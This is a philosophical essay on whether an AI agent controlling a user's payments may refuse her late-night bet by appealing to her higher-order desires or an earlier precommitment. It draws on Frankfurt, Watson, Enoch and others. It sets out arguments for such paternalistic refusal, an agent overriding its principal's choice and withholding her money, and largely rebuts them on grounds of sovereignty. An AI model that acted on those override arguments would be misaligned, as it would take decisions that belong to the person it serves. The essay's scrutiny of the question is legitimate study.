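# Higher-order desires and precommitment as grounds for an AI to override people's choices

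## What it means to enforce what someone wants to want

A higher-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. A smoker who craves a cigarette has a first-order desire, a desire to do or have something. If she also wishes the craving would go away, she has a higher-order desire. A person precommits when she restricts choices she expects to face later, or makes them harder to make, as when she hands a friend her car keys on the way into a party. Writers on autonomy and medical ethics have used these ideas to argue that stopping a person from doing what she wants at the moment can be a way of respecting her, if it serves what she wants to want or what she arranged beforehand. The argument now also applies to AI agents, programs that act for a user and may control her calendar, messages or money, because they can stop her from doing what she wants, for example by declining to make a payment.

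Autonomy is ordinarily a barrier to interference. A competent adult governs herself, so others may not overrule her for her own good. The defender of enforcement wants to use autonomy as a reason for overruling her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains autonomy as governing oneself by motives that are one's own, and divides the conditions philosophers have proposed for it into two kinds. Competency conditions concern abilities such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity conditions concern whether a choice fits the person's deeper commitments. Higher-order desires belong to the second kind, because on the most influential accounts, including Harry Frankfurt's, authenticity depends on whether a person endorses the desire that moves her.

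### Ulysses and the Sirens

The usual illustration comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in Samuel Butler's translation (1900). Ulysses (Odysseus) must sail past the Sirens, whose singing lures men to their deaths. In LibreTexts' *Book XII*, the goddess Circe warns him that a heap of rotting corpses surrounds the Sirens. He still wants to hear the song, so he stops his crew's ears with wax and orders them to lash him to the mast, and to bind him tighter if he begs for release. When the singing begins, he frowns at them to free him. Two of the men tie him with stronger ropes while the others row on, and the crew untie him once the Sirens are out of earshot.

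Ulysses gave an explicit order to the people who would have to carry it out. It dealt with one danger, which he had described to them, and everyone aboard could foresee when the order would lapse, since the ship would soon leave the singing behind. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, thinks the crew are fairly well justified in ignoring his later plea, even if he says he has changed his mind, because a change of mind was exactly what he wanted them to guard against. Dworkin also stresses that Ulysses had asked for this measure, so he did consent at some point.

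In a Ulysses contract, a person instructs others in advance to hold her to a plan even if she later objects. In psychiatric care, this takes the form of a self-binding directive, in which a patient consents in advance to treatment she expects to refuse in a crisis. Advocates have promoted such directives since the 1970s, according to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021). An ordinary advance directive also records a patient's wishes for a future crisis, but a self-binding directive differs in that the patient cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it, as the German study *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (2022) points out.

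A commitment device, such as a savings account that stays locked until a set date, can help hold a person to an earlier decision without anyone having to hear an objection. A Ulysses contract requires someone to hear the person's plea and refuse it. Ulysses' crew mostly avoided this because they had wax in their ears. An AI agent would receive the full plea and any reasons the person gave, which might include some she could not have known about when she gave the order.

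### Enforcement and paternalism

Enforcement means making a choice impossible or burdensome despite the person's present objection. Reminders, advice and nudges are not enforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, following Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, describes a nudge as a way of presenting choices that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or changing economic incentives much. For example, an agent that asks "are you sure?" before it pays a bookmaker is nudging.

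Persuasion can have faults too. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, discusses George Tsai's argument that someone can leave another person little room to think by giving her many reasons while rushing her to decide. But even after a bad attempt at persuasion, she can still place the bet. If the agent that controls her money refuses to pay, she has to find another way to place the bet, and there may not be one.

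The encyclopedia defines paternalism as interfering with another person's liberty or autonomy without her consent, and only because one believes she will be better off. A bank that blocks a payment because it thinks the customer gambles too much is acting paternalistically, but a bank that blocks the same payment to protect itself from fraud is not. Ulysses consented to being restrained before the song and objected during it, and the definition does not settle which of these counts.

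Cholbi argues that an intervention is not paternalistic if the person has given minimally rational consent to it, because it then follows the person's own judgment. He applies this to psychiatric patients who agree to forcible treatment for periods when they will be incompetent. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023) likewise recommends such directives for disorders in which decision-making capacity (the ability to understand, appreciate, reason about and communicate a particular decision) comes and goes. But *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (2020) describes a harder case, in which clinicians would usually enforce the contract while the patient is most likely still legally competent. Someone who objects while competent has a much better claim that her objection expresses her own will.

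Voluntariness raises a related difficulty. Soft paternalists would stop only choices that are not voluntary, while hard paternalists would sometimes stop voluntary ones too. John Stuart Mill's example, as the encyclopedia retells it, is a man about to step on to a damaged bridge whom a bystander cannot warn because they share no language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, she must let him go. A hard paternalist thinks she may sometimes keep holding him. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, as Hanna explains in *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018), drew the line between voluntary self-regarding choices and those that are substantially nonvoluntary.

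Feinberg opposed hard paternalism in the criminal law. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson traces that opposition to an ideal of personal sovereignty. Sovereignty is a person's right to have the final say on matters that are hers to decide, whether or not she decides well. On this view, she has as much right to make a foolish bet with her own money as a shrewd one.

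### A bet at half past eleven

In a constructed example, a woman bets online at night through an AI agent that controls her payments, so no money reaches the bookmaker unless the agent sends it. At half past eleven tonight, she tells it to place a bet on a tennis match. As far as the agent can tell, she is sober, knows the odds and wants to bet. The three versions of her case differ only in what happened earlier.

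In version one, she wishes she did not want to bet. She has told the agent this more than once, and meant it, but has never asked it to act on the wish. In version two, she has told the agent to refuse any bet after ten at night, whatever she says later. In version three, she has said nothing about it, and the agent has inferred the wish from her history of late bets, deposits she tried to reverse the next morning, and a few searches for advice on giving up gambling.

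An agent that refuses her relies in version one on a fact about her desires, and in version two on permission she gave it at a particular time. These justifications are separate, but they are easy to confuse because people who want to be rid of a desire often ask for help in resisting it. Suppose the woman likes gambling and is content to like it, but gives the ten o'clock order because she has noticed that she picks badly when she is tired. She has authorized the refusal without wishing to want something else. Ulysses seems to be in the same position. He had himself tied up so that he could enjoy the song, and Homer's account of the episode never has him wishing to be rid of the longing.

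A person can also have the wish without authorizing anyone to enforce it. The woman in version one may want to beat the habit by her own efforts, or may think that an occasional bad night is less bad than giving a program control over her money. She may not have decided. Dworkin considers smokers who know the risks and wish to stop but lack the willpower. He sees no theoretical problem in coercing them, since coercion here only helps them carry out their own goals, but he concedes in a parenthesis that only some of those affected wish to be prevented from smoking. This concession is important because wanting to stop is different from wanting others to stop you, and even a person who wants both may never have given anyone permission.

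Cholbi would judge version one more severely than Dworkin's remark about smokers implies. In one of his examples, a mother wants her adult child not to drink and is confident that the child has already decided to abstain. She hides an invitation from a hard-drinking friend. Cholbi counts this as paternalism, but of a comparatively mild kind, because she interferes only with the child's ability to carry out an aim and not with the choice of aims. The child has not asked for her help, and sharing the child's aim does not give her the child's consent. The woman in version one has arguably made less of a commitment than the child, since wishing she did not want to bet is less than deciding not to.

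In version two, the woman's authorization specifies who may refuse her, what they may refuse and from what hour. In version one she has only a wish, so an agent acting on it would have to set the terms itself, including whether to start at ten o'clock or midnight, whether to cover all bets or only large ones, and whether to warn her or block her. Those choices would be the agent's, however sincere her wish. The order in version two avoids this problem, but the woman who gave it is now telling the agent to ignore it, so giving priority to the earlier instruction needs a separate justification.

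In version three, she has neither avowed a wish nor given an order. The agent's inference might be wrong, since she may have reversed the deposits because rent was due and made the searches for her brother. If the inference is right, it gives the agent only the fact about her desires that it had in version one, and this time she has not acknowledged it. The claim that she would agree to the refusal if she thought about it clearly is a prediction about consent, and the agent could ask her instead. Dworkin is wary of arguments that a person's real will is whatever she would choose if she were fully rational, so that nobody who imposes it is truly opposing her. He sees no advantage in disguising an interference that way. He does allow hypothetical agreement a role in justifying some paternalistic laws, but warns that a dispute about what rational people would accept can actually be a dispute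 about values.

In versions one and three, where the agent has no order to rely on, it might be practicing what Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, calls internal paternalism. Paternalism is internal when the paternalist treats a person's current judgment as mistaken by a standard within her own outlook, which may include her "true" or "ideal" self, and external when the standard comes entirely from outside. An agent that refuses the bet because the woman herself would rather not want it is using an internal standard. This differs from refusing because gambling is bad for people, but Ben-Moshe classes both as paternalism.

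Late-night gambling is sometimes not really voluntary. The encyclopedia's entry on autonomy gives the example of addicted smokers, who govern their own lives in general but may be helpless over smoking. If the woman is in that state tonight, a soft paternalist has grounds to intervene, but the same grounds would apply if she had expressed no wish and given no order. Her wish and her order give a separate reason to intervene only if the bet is voluntary, or if the wish is part of what makes it less than voluntary.

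The agent claims to respect her, not only to do her good. Cholbi understands respect for a person's agency as treating her will as authoritative because it is hers, even when she exercises it badly. An agent that refused the bet merely to leave her richer in the morning might benefit her, but it could not claim to respect her in this sense. It would have to base the refusal on her own will, and for that it has her wish in version one, her order in version two and its own inference in version three. Which of these, if any, lets the agent refuse her tonight and still claim to respect her?

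## How a higher-order desire could make a choice less a person's own

In version one of the betting case, the woman asks her agent to place a bet, and the only thing weighing against the request is her wish that she did not want to gamble. To refuse her and still claim to respect her, the agent needs a reason to think that the wish represents her better than the request does. The best-known candidate comes from Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Watson reprinted the essay in *Free Will* (1982), along with his own critique of it.

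### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt starts with first-order desires, which people share with other animals. A person has many of them at once, and most never lead her to do anything. He calls the desire that moves her to act, or would move her if she acted, her "will". Her will can differ from her intention. If she firmly intends to work this evening but goes out instead because her desire to go out is stronger, then that desire is her will.

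People also have desires about their desires, and Frankfurt separates two kinds. One is wanting simply to have a certain desire. A physician who treats drug addicts might want to feel their craving because he thinks he could help them better if he knew what it was like. He does not want to take the drug, and Frankfurt adds that he may prudently make it impossible for himself to take it. Ulysses is in a similar position at the mast. The other kind is a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act. For example, a man might want his desire to concentrate on his work to win out over his other desires.

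The woman who wishes to be free of her craving to gamble may want it to stop leading to bets, which would be a second-order volition. Or she may only want the craving to go away, and prefer betting to sitting up wanting to bet for as long as she feels it. Watson (1975) points out in *Free Agency* that someone can get rid of a troublesome desire by satisfying it as well as by taking a cold shower. So her wish does not by itself count against placing the bet, and an agent that knew only of the wish would have to find out which she meant.

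Frankfurt then compares three addicts with the same physical addiction, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain. He hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it, but always fails. Frankfurt says that because the addict has a second-order volition in favour of refraining, he makes the desire to refrain "more truly his own" and withdraws himself from the desire for the drug. It then makes sense for him to say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his, and that he takes it against his will.

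The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting desires and may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he does not care which desire wins. Frankfurt counts very young children and all nonhuman animals with desires as wantons, and says adults sometimes act wantonly. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to restore the craving if it faded. His will is not free, since he would take the drug whatever he wanted his will to be. But Frankfurt thinks he takes it freely, because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to move him. So on this theory, the unwilling addict's act is not fully his because he opposes the craving, not because the craving is irresistible.

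Gerald Dworkin developed a similar theory in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he first held that a person who identifies with her motives is autonomous unless others have influenced her so decisively that we cannot think of the identification as her own choice. He later dropped the requirement that she identify with them. *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) quotes his definition of autonomy as "a second-order capacity of persons to reflect critically upon their first-order preferences" and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order preferences and values. Dworkin adds that her choices must come from this capacity under "procedural independence", meaning without coercion, manipulation and the like. On his later version, the woman could bet against her own wish and still be autonomous,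 provided she is able to think about her gambling and do something about it.

### The argument for override

Frankfurt and Dworkin wanted to say what kind of individual freedom deserves protection, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*. A choice that fits a person's own values deserves it even if others would choose differently, whereas a weak-willed choice against her better judgment may not. A defender of enforcement can turn this thought into an argument about the bet:

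1. The woman is about to act on a desire that she does not want to move her.
2. Someone who acts on a desire she rejects in this way is not governing herself.
3. Stopping an act in which a person is not governing herself takes away none of her autonomy.
4. So stopping the bet takes away none of her autonomy.

Frankfurt does not draw this conclusion. His essay is about what makes someone a person and what makes her will free, and it does not discuss when others may interfere. His account also gives the defender only limited support. In Frankfurt's sense, the woman exercises freedom of the will when she brings her will into line with her second-order volition. If the agent declines the payment, she has not done that. The desire to bet is still the one that would have moved her, but she cannot act on it. She may lose less money, and repeatedly blocking her bets may weaken the habit, but on the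 night itself the agent has not given her the will she wants.

Premise 3 is open to doubt even if premise 2 is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joel Feinberg found at least four meanings of "autonomy", including the actual condition of governing oneself and a set of rights that express a person's sovereignty. A person could fail to govern herself on one occasion and still have the right to decide.

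Frankfurt's theory is supposed to support premise 2, but the premise as stated is too broad. People often act on traits they would rather not have. According to the encyclopedia, many of a person's traits are authentically hers, and she can fairly answer for them, even though she does not fully approve of them. If a man who wishes he were less competitive plays to win, the choice is still his own. The unwilling addict is a more persuasive example because he also cannot stop. If he could, taking a drug he thinks he should leave alone would be ordinary weakness of will.

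Watson concedes in a footnote that a conflict between what a person judges best and what she is inclined to do does not distinguish weakness of will from compulsion. He thinks that distinguishing them would require a careful look at what it means to call a desire strong. The conflict in the woman's case would be the same whether she could easily have put her phone down or had tried and failed. The defender of override could require that the desire be very hard to resist. But the argument would then rest on her lack of self-control, which is a soft paternalist's reason for intervening and does not depend on her higher-order desire.

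Premise 2 also requires too much self-government. The encyclopedia distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal status of being responsible and able to speak for oneself, from ideal autonomy, which few people, if any, may reach. Most adults must count as autonomous in the basic sense, because this status protects them from unchecked paternalism. Acting only on desires one endorses seems much closer to the ideal. If people lost their protection from interference whenever they fell short of that ideal, almost nobody would be protected.

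### Why a desire about a desire should count for more

Even if the defender limits the argument to cravings that a person can barely resist, the defender still has to explain why the woman's desire to refrain is her own in a way that her desire to bet is not, since she has both desires at half past eleven.

Watson thinks Frankfurt has no answer. Second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire. A person might even be a wanton about them, and not care which one wins. If she needs a third-order desire to settle the matter, the same question arises about that desire, which starts a regress. For instance, the woman might wish that she did not want to gamble, and also wish that she could stop minding that she does, because she suspects she is being hard on herself over small sums. If the highest desire settles the matter, the agent should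 place the bet. But she might then have an even higher desire not to go easy on herself.

Frankfurt does not require people to form their higher-order desires with special care. In a note to the 1971 essay, he says that a person may be capricious and irresponsible in forming her second-order volitions, which are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress. In 1971 he wrote that a person can end it by identifying herself decisively with one of her first-order desires. Her commitment then "resounds" through all the higher levels, because in making it she has decided that no further question about it remains. Watson replied that this merely forbids the climb to higher orders, and does so arbitrarily. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later agreed his notion of decisive commitment had been "terribly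 obscure".

Frankfurt's second attempt, in *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, explains a decisive commitment as one that a person makes without reservation, when she sees no reason to go on deliberating. He compares her to someone checking a sum. She could keep checking forever, but stopping once she is confident of the answer is not arbitrary, even though she may be wrong, as anyone who deliberates may be. This is a fair reply to the charge of arbitrariness, but it mostly leaves Watson's question about authority unanswered. A person can be quite sure that she wants to be rid of a desire and still wonder why that certainty should outrank the desire.

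Later still, Frankfurt appealed to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as an absence of "restlessness or resistance" to the motives that move a person. Satisfaction is not a further desire or decision, so nothing further has to endorse it, and the regress does not start. But people can stop resisting because they are worn out. If the woman loses so often that she no longer has the energy to mind, she is satisfied with her desire to gamble in this sense. Her bets would then become her own at the point when she seems most in need of help.

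Each of these replies also means that the argument for override applies in fewer cases. If she is torn between wanting to give up gambling and wanting to be someone who can enjoy it, she may have no second-order volition, as Frankfurt says of unresolved conflicts at that level. The later theory requires her to reject the desire wholeheartedly, and she does not if she deplores her gambling at breakfast and defends it at midnight. Other philosophers doubt that wholeheartedness is a good standard. Edwina Barvosa-Carter, as summarized in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that ambivalence is an inescapable part of much decision-making, particularly for mixed-race people who have inherited conflicting values and traditions. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* objects that the ideal treats ambivalence and conflict as defects.

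### Values and standing policies

Watson proposes looking instead at what a person values. He distinguishes her valuational system, the considerations that lead her to judge what she should do, from her motivational system, the considerations that move her to act. She acts freely when her actions come from her values. These are roughly the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make up a good and defensible life. On this view, it does not matter whether a desire is about another desire. Watson thinks that people who deliberate usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they would like to move them to act.

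A person's desires can differ from her values in two ways. She may see nothing good in what she wants, like Watson's squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Or she may see some good in it but want it more strongly than she values it. Watson also contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and he believes he gives up nothing by abstaining. The other has decided that celibacy is the most fulfilling life for him, but he sees some good in sex and counts its absence as a loss.

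An enforcer who followed Watson would therefore ask the woman what she thinks of betting, and would pay less attention to what she thinks of wanting to bet. If she sees no good at all in betting, like the first of the two men, a refusal takes away nothing she values. If she thinks that betting makes a tennis match more fun, but that the fun is not worth what she loses, each refusal takes away something she values, even if the enforcer is right about her overall judgment.

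The enforcer would also have to decide when to ask. Watson notes that some desires colour a person's evaluations, so that she is inclined to call the thing worthwhile only while she wants it. Afterwards she is likely to regret this influence and think she should guard against it. He admits that this makes a person's values hard to identify. If the woman says at half past eleven that the bet is a good idea, the craving may have coloured her judgment, or she may hold a view about small pleasures that she is too embarrassed to defend in the morning.

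Frankfurt came to think that a person's judgment of what is best does not settle which desires are her own. He imagined concluding that it was undesirable for him to seek his children's well-being. He suspected that he would go on loving them anyway, and, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denied that this would show that he had become alienated from the desire. If he is right, an enforcer who sided with his judgment would override something more central to him.

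Michael Bratman locates a person's standpoint in her plans. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) starts from the fact that people organize their lives over time. They settle some things in advance and fit other decisions around them, without constantly reconsidering them. A policy is a general plan of this kind, and some policies concern which desires to treat as reasons when deciding what to do. The woman might have a policy of giving no weight to the urge to bet, so that she doesn't count it as a reason even when she feels it. For Bratman, such a policy can represent her standpoint as long as it does not conflict with her other policies about which desires to treat as reasons. Its authority comes from helping to connect her life over months and years, not merely from being about a desire.

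An enforcer who followed Bratman would look for a record of conduct, such as whether the woman has set a budget that leaves out gambling, deleted the betting apps, or turned down friends who wanted to go to the races. Repeated sincere wishes would not be enough, and in version one she may have nothing more. In version two, her order to refuse bets after ten looks more like part of a policy, although someone can also give an order on impulse. Even if she has a policy, a request that departs from it might be a lapse, an exception or the first sign that she has revised or dropped it.

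Bratman and Watson each avoid the claim that a desire gains authority by being about another desire, but they still choose one part of the person to represent her. In *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, Whittingham objects to this in a whole family of theories, including Frankfurt's and Watson's. She observes that when a government rules a country, it is comparatively easy to say who governs and who obeys, but in self-government they are the same person, and it is hard to explain how one part of her acquires authority over the rest. Whittingham would connect autonomy to how rich and broad a person's perspective is when she decides, and would treat it as a matter of degree. On her approach, an enforcer might ask whether the woman had her rent, her plans and her enjoyment of tennis in mind when she asked for the bet, without assuming that any of them should take priority.

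### Where the higher-order desire came from

A person can also acquire a higher-order desire in ways that make it a poor guide to who she is. Suppose a woman who grew up in a strict religious community is attracted to other women and wishes she were not. She has a sincere second-order volition that these desires should never move her, and she is ashamed when they do. By premise 2, an agent that refused to send affectionate messages from her to another woman would take away none of her autonomy, because she rejects the desire behind them. Most people would say that her community had interfered with her life and that the agent was continuing the interference.

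Frankfurt's theory has trouble accommodating that reaction because it is neutral about where higher-order desires come from. In the 1971 essay, he finds it coherent that someone else could be responsible for a person's having a free will, and he thinks that a willing addict deliberately addicted by someone else may be fully responsible for taking the drug. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson raises the case of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people to want the lives it assigns them. Those people might well have effective second-order volitions. Watson admits in a note that his own theory faces the same difficulty, since conditioning can supply values as easily as desires.

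Watson had noticed a related problem in *Free Agency*. A person who learned to think that divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it when she no longer sees any reason to stay married. Her aversion resembles a value more than an appetite does, because she would express it by calling divorce wrong and would feel guilty if she went against it. Watson still classes it with the appetites, because it persists independently of her judgment. A wish not to want something can be like this too. If an AI agent proposes to enforce such a wish, it may also have helped to produce it.

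Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence is meant to exclude such cases, but it works only if we can tell manipulation from ordinary upbringing. John Christman proposed a test in 1991. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, a person who acts on a desire is autonomous only if she would not reject that desire after minimally rational reflection on how she came to have it. If the woman from the religious community would disown her wish once she saw how fear and shame had produced it, the wish fails the test and an enforcer cannot rely on it. The test applies to first-order desires too. Perhaps the gambler would disown her craving once she understood how a bookmaker's free bets had encouraged it. Both the craving and her disgust at it might fail, in which case neither could be taken to represent what she wants.

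The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two difficulties with Christman's condition. A person might freely give up her autonomy, for example by joining a group that demands complete obedience. Her present desires would then have an unobjectionable history, although she would no longer govern herself. A person might also endorse a desire but condemn how others gave it to her. A pianist whose parents forced her to practise can resent what they did and still love playing, and it would be odd to conclude that her love of the piano is not her own.

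The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the more damaging doubt that oppression or manipulation may have shaped a person's judgments about herself as much as it shaped her other desires. The woman from the religious community may look back on her childhood and conclude that it taught her right from wrong. She would then pass Christman's test because her upbringing succeeded so completely. It is hard to require that her reflection be free of such influences, because every standpoint from which she might reflect has a history she did not choose. In practice, an enforcer would also have to predict the result of reflection that the person has probably never done.

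### Huckleberry Finn and the better desire

Sometimes the desire a person rejects seems to express her better than the one she endorses. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly discusses an example from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has been taught that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner, and he believes it. His conscience troubles him until he decides to turn Jim in, and he paddles off to do it. Two men stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them the truth, finds he cannot, and says Jim is white. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

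Arpaly thinks Huck cannot betray Jim because, during their time together, he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, with hopes and fears of his own. In her view, Huck is responding to Jim's humanity, which is the fact that matters morally, and not merely giving in to a soft-hearted impulse. He could not put this reason into words, and he would reject the conclusion if someone else did. Arpaly still gives him credit for what he does, even though he believes it is wrong.

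In Frankfurt's terms, Huck wants his desire to do what he thinks is right to be the one that moves him, and a desire that he regards as weakness moves him instead. The unwilling addict's predicament has the same structure. Each of them resolves to do one thing, finds himself unable to do it, and reproaches himself. An enforcer who accepted premise 2 would have to treat them alike, and would hand Jim over for Huck's sake. (The harm to Jim is reason enough not to do it, of course, but premise 2 concerns only whether the act is Huck's own.)

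A defender of the hierarchy might answer that Arpaly is assessing moral credit, not autonomy. Arpaly would accept that the two differ somewhat, since she thinks philosophers use the word "autonomy" for several different things. But crediting Huck makes sense only if his act reveals something about him. Frankfurt's later work supports this too. He called a person's experience of being unable to bring herself to will anything else "volitional necessity", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's notes he came to regard it as the best indication of where she stands. Huck's inability to betray Jim seems to be an example. But the addict cannot will otherwise either, and Frankfurt had treated his inability as an outside force. Someone who knew only that a person cannot do what she has resolved to do could not tell whether the inability showed where she stood or was an outside force.

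One could distinguish them by saying that Huck, unlike the addict, is responding to good reasons. Knutzen defends theories on which autonomy depends partly on a person's capacity to recognize and respond to the norms that apply to her choices, and such a theory could support Huck's sympathy over his conscience. But an agent that relied on it in the woman's case would have to judge whether betting on tennis is a reasonable way to spend an evening. It would then be using its own view of what is worth doing to decide which of her desires is really hers, which the appeal to higher-order desires was supposed to make unnecessary.

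*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) argues that autonomy is a normative and practical matter, something that people claim, dispute and resolve, and that part of the difficulty comes from treating it as a metaphysical one. If that is right, when the woman insists that tonight's bet is her own decision, she is making a claim that the agent has to answer. It cannot do so by pointing out that she also has a conflicting wish, because she already knows that.

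The conflict between her wish and her bets still gives an agent good reason to think that something is wrong. People who keep doing what they wish they did not want to do are often unhappy, and sometimes they are acting from compulsion. They may also feel shame that someone else taught them, hold themselves to a standard that does not suit them, or be changing their minds. The agent cannot tell from the conflict alone whether the problem is her gambling or her wish not to want to gamble.

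## Whether wanting to want something gives permission to be made to do it

Suppose the woman's wish to stop wanting to gamble passes every test. She formed it freely, she holds it wholeheartedly, and it fits her values better than the bet does. The argument for override still needs a premise connecting her wish to what the agent may do to her. That premise is that stopping her from acting on a desire she rejects takes away none of her autonomy.

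### Wanting to want, wanting to do and wanting to be made to

A person can want to want something, want to do it, or want someone to make her do it. People often have all three attitudes at once, but each can occur alone, so one is not proof of the others.

A man whose friends love opera wishes that he loved it too. He wants to want to go with them tonight, but he does not want to go, because he would be bored, and he would resent it if they made him. A smoker wants a cigarette, wishes she did not, and does not want anyone to make her smoke it. A wedding guest does not want to dance and has no wish to like dancing, but he hopes his cousins will drag him on to the floor, because it would show that they want him there.

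In the first version of the betting case, the agent knows that the woman wants to be rid of a desire, but not whether she wants the agent to stop her.

Even if she does want that, she has not yet given permission. If the wedding guest says "no, thank you" and his cousins guess correctly that he hopes they will insist, he has still told them no. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes consent as a power to change what others may do, and points out that a power has its usual effect only when someone exercises it. A runner who would have won under other conditions does not get the medal. Enoch also mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking.

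Grill's argument in *Respect for what?* could be used to defend override without the person's permission. He argues that respecting a person's preferences means respecting all of them, and that her preference about being interfered with has no special priority. Where they conflict, he would weigh them by intensity, measured by what she would give up to satisfy each. Someone who would pay $5 to eat her cake and $7 to keep it has, on balance, a $2 preference for keeping it. The man at Mill's damaged bridge wants to cross, but he wants much more to stay out of the river, and most of his other preferences depend on his surviving, so his preferences as a whole favour stopping him. By the same method, the woman's wish to be free of gambling and her plans for the money might together outweigh her desire to bet and her dislike of being refused.

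But Grill thinks that choices deserve respect separately from preferences. In his example, a vegetarian picks up a beef wrap by mistake. His colleague has good reason to step in, but it would still be somewhat disrespectful to replace the wrap on his tray with a hummus one. To isolate the disrespect, Grill imagines that the vegetarian is indifferent between two hummus wraps and takes the one on the left. A colleague who swaps it for the other frustrates no preference about lunch, but Grill still considers the swap disrespectful. So on his view, an agent might be justified in refusing the bet and still fail to respect the woman's choice.

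### Enoch's distinction

Enoch explains this by separating two things people mean by "autonomy": authenticity, which he calls non-alienation, and sovereignty, or having the last word.

His example of sovereignty is deliberately trivial. His daughter worries about his health and sometimes withholds the salt at dinner. He appreciates her concern, but sometimes he insists. If she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy by taking over a decision that was his to make, even though he has no deep commitments about salt.

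Enoch's medical examples of authenticity give the defender of override some support. Two conscious patients refuse a blood transfusion that would save their lives, one because she is a Christian Scientist and the other because he is terrified of needles. Enoch uses Frankfurt's higher-order desires to explain why their refusals differ. The Christian Scientist wants to be moved by her desire to refuse, and that desire belongs to a coherent set of commitments. The anxious man may wish to be rid of his fear, or wish that his love of life would overcome it. Enoch thinks that transfusing the Christian Scientist would assault her very self, but that transfusing the anxious man would not assault his. If the patients faint, the main problem with treating the anxious man disappears, but the Christian Scientist's commitment still counts against the transfusion.

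The woman's higher-order desire makes her desire to bet resemble the fear of needles, so refusing her is less serious than refusing someone who regards gambling as one of the pleasures of his life. But Enoch is unsure whether a doctor may transfuse the anxious man while he is awake and refusing, and he thinks doing so is worse than transfusing a patient who agrees. The man's fear may be shallow, but the decision about his body is still his. The same concern applies to the woman, who is awake and asking for the bet.

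The argument for override is plausible only if "autonomy" means authenticity, or living by one's deep commitments. If the agent blocks a desire that the woman rejects, it may leave her authenticity intact but still violate her sovereignty, which is her authority to decide for herself. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), Enoch makes the same point about weakness of will. A paternalist who stops a weak-willed person from giving in may bring her life closer to her deep commitments and still violate her sovereignty.

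The distinction also limits how far an enforcer can rely on a prediction that the person would agree. Enoch thinks that what a person would consent to, under conditions that bring out her deeper commitments, can sometimes meet the concern about authenticity, but not the concern about sovereignty when she has actually decided otherwise. He gives the example of a composer who seems to have made a mistake in a score. Someone who corrects it in her absence might plausibly claim to respect her sovereignty. If she is there insisting that the note is right, people can argue with her, and they might even change it out of loyalty to her deeper musical commitments, but they cannot claim that doing so respects her sovereignty.

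### Hugo's lunch

Schwan's *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters* uses two cases about lunch to isolate sovereignty. Sally and Hugo are both running late for a noon talk, and each recently decided to go on a low-carb diet. A colleague offers to pick up their lunches and texts to ask whether they want a salad or a hoagie (a long filled sandwich). Sally asks for the salad, and Hugo asks for the hoagie.

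Schwan thinks the colleague should bring Sally and Hugo what each asked for. He stipulates that they have the same deep commitments, so if only authenticity mattered, she would bring them the same lunch. The only relevant difference is what each of them decided. If she brings Hugo a salad, his lunch will suit his diet, but she will have made a decision that was his to make. Schwan says that readers who think she should bring Hugo the salad anyway can still accept his point if they agree that she has more reason to bring one to Sally than to Hugo.

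Hugo has made a stronger commitment than the betting woman in version one, since he has decided to diet and she has only wished that her desires were different. If his decision does not authorize his colleague to overrule his order, it is hard to see how the woman's wish could authorize the agent to overrule hers. The colleague could text back to ask whether Hugo is still avoiding bread. He could then reconsider, and if he repeated his order, she would know he had not forgotten his diet.

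A defender might object that the colleague is doing Hugo a favour and could have declined to bring him anything. People are generally free not to help, and a human assistant who objects to gambling could refuse to handle anyone's bets without claiming to know what they really want. But the reason for declining can matter. Enoch considers a woman who is deeply committed to sexual modesty but, one evening, wants to sleep with the man she is having a drink with. He tentatively suggests that the man offends against her sovereignty if he turns her down only because sex would not fit her commitments. The agent declines the bet for the same kind of reason. It also controls the money of the woman who wants to bet, so when it declines to act, it withholds something that belongs to her.

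### What decision-making capacity can show

The woman is sober, knows the odds and can say why she wants the bet. A natural reply to the defender is that she has decision-making capacity, so her decision stands. Medical ethicists often reason this way, holding that respect for autonomy requires doctors to follow a patient's decision if she has capacity, but not if she lacks it. Schwan agrees that capacity is important but disagrees with this account of its role.

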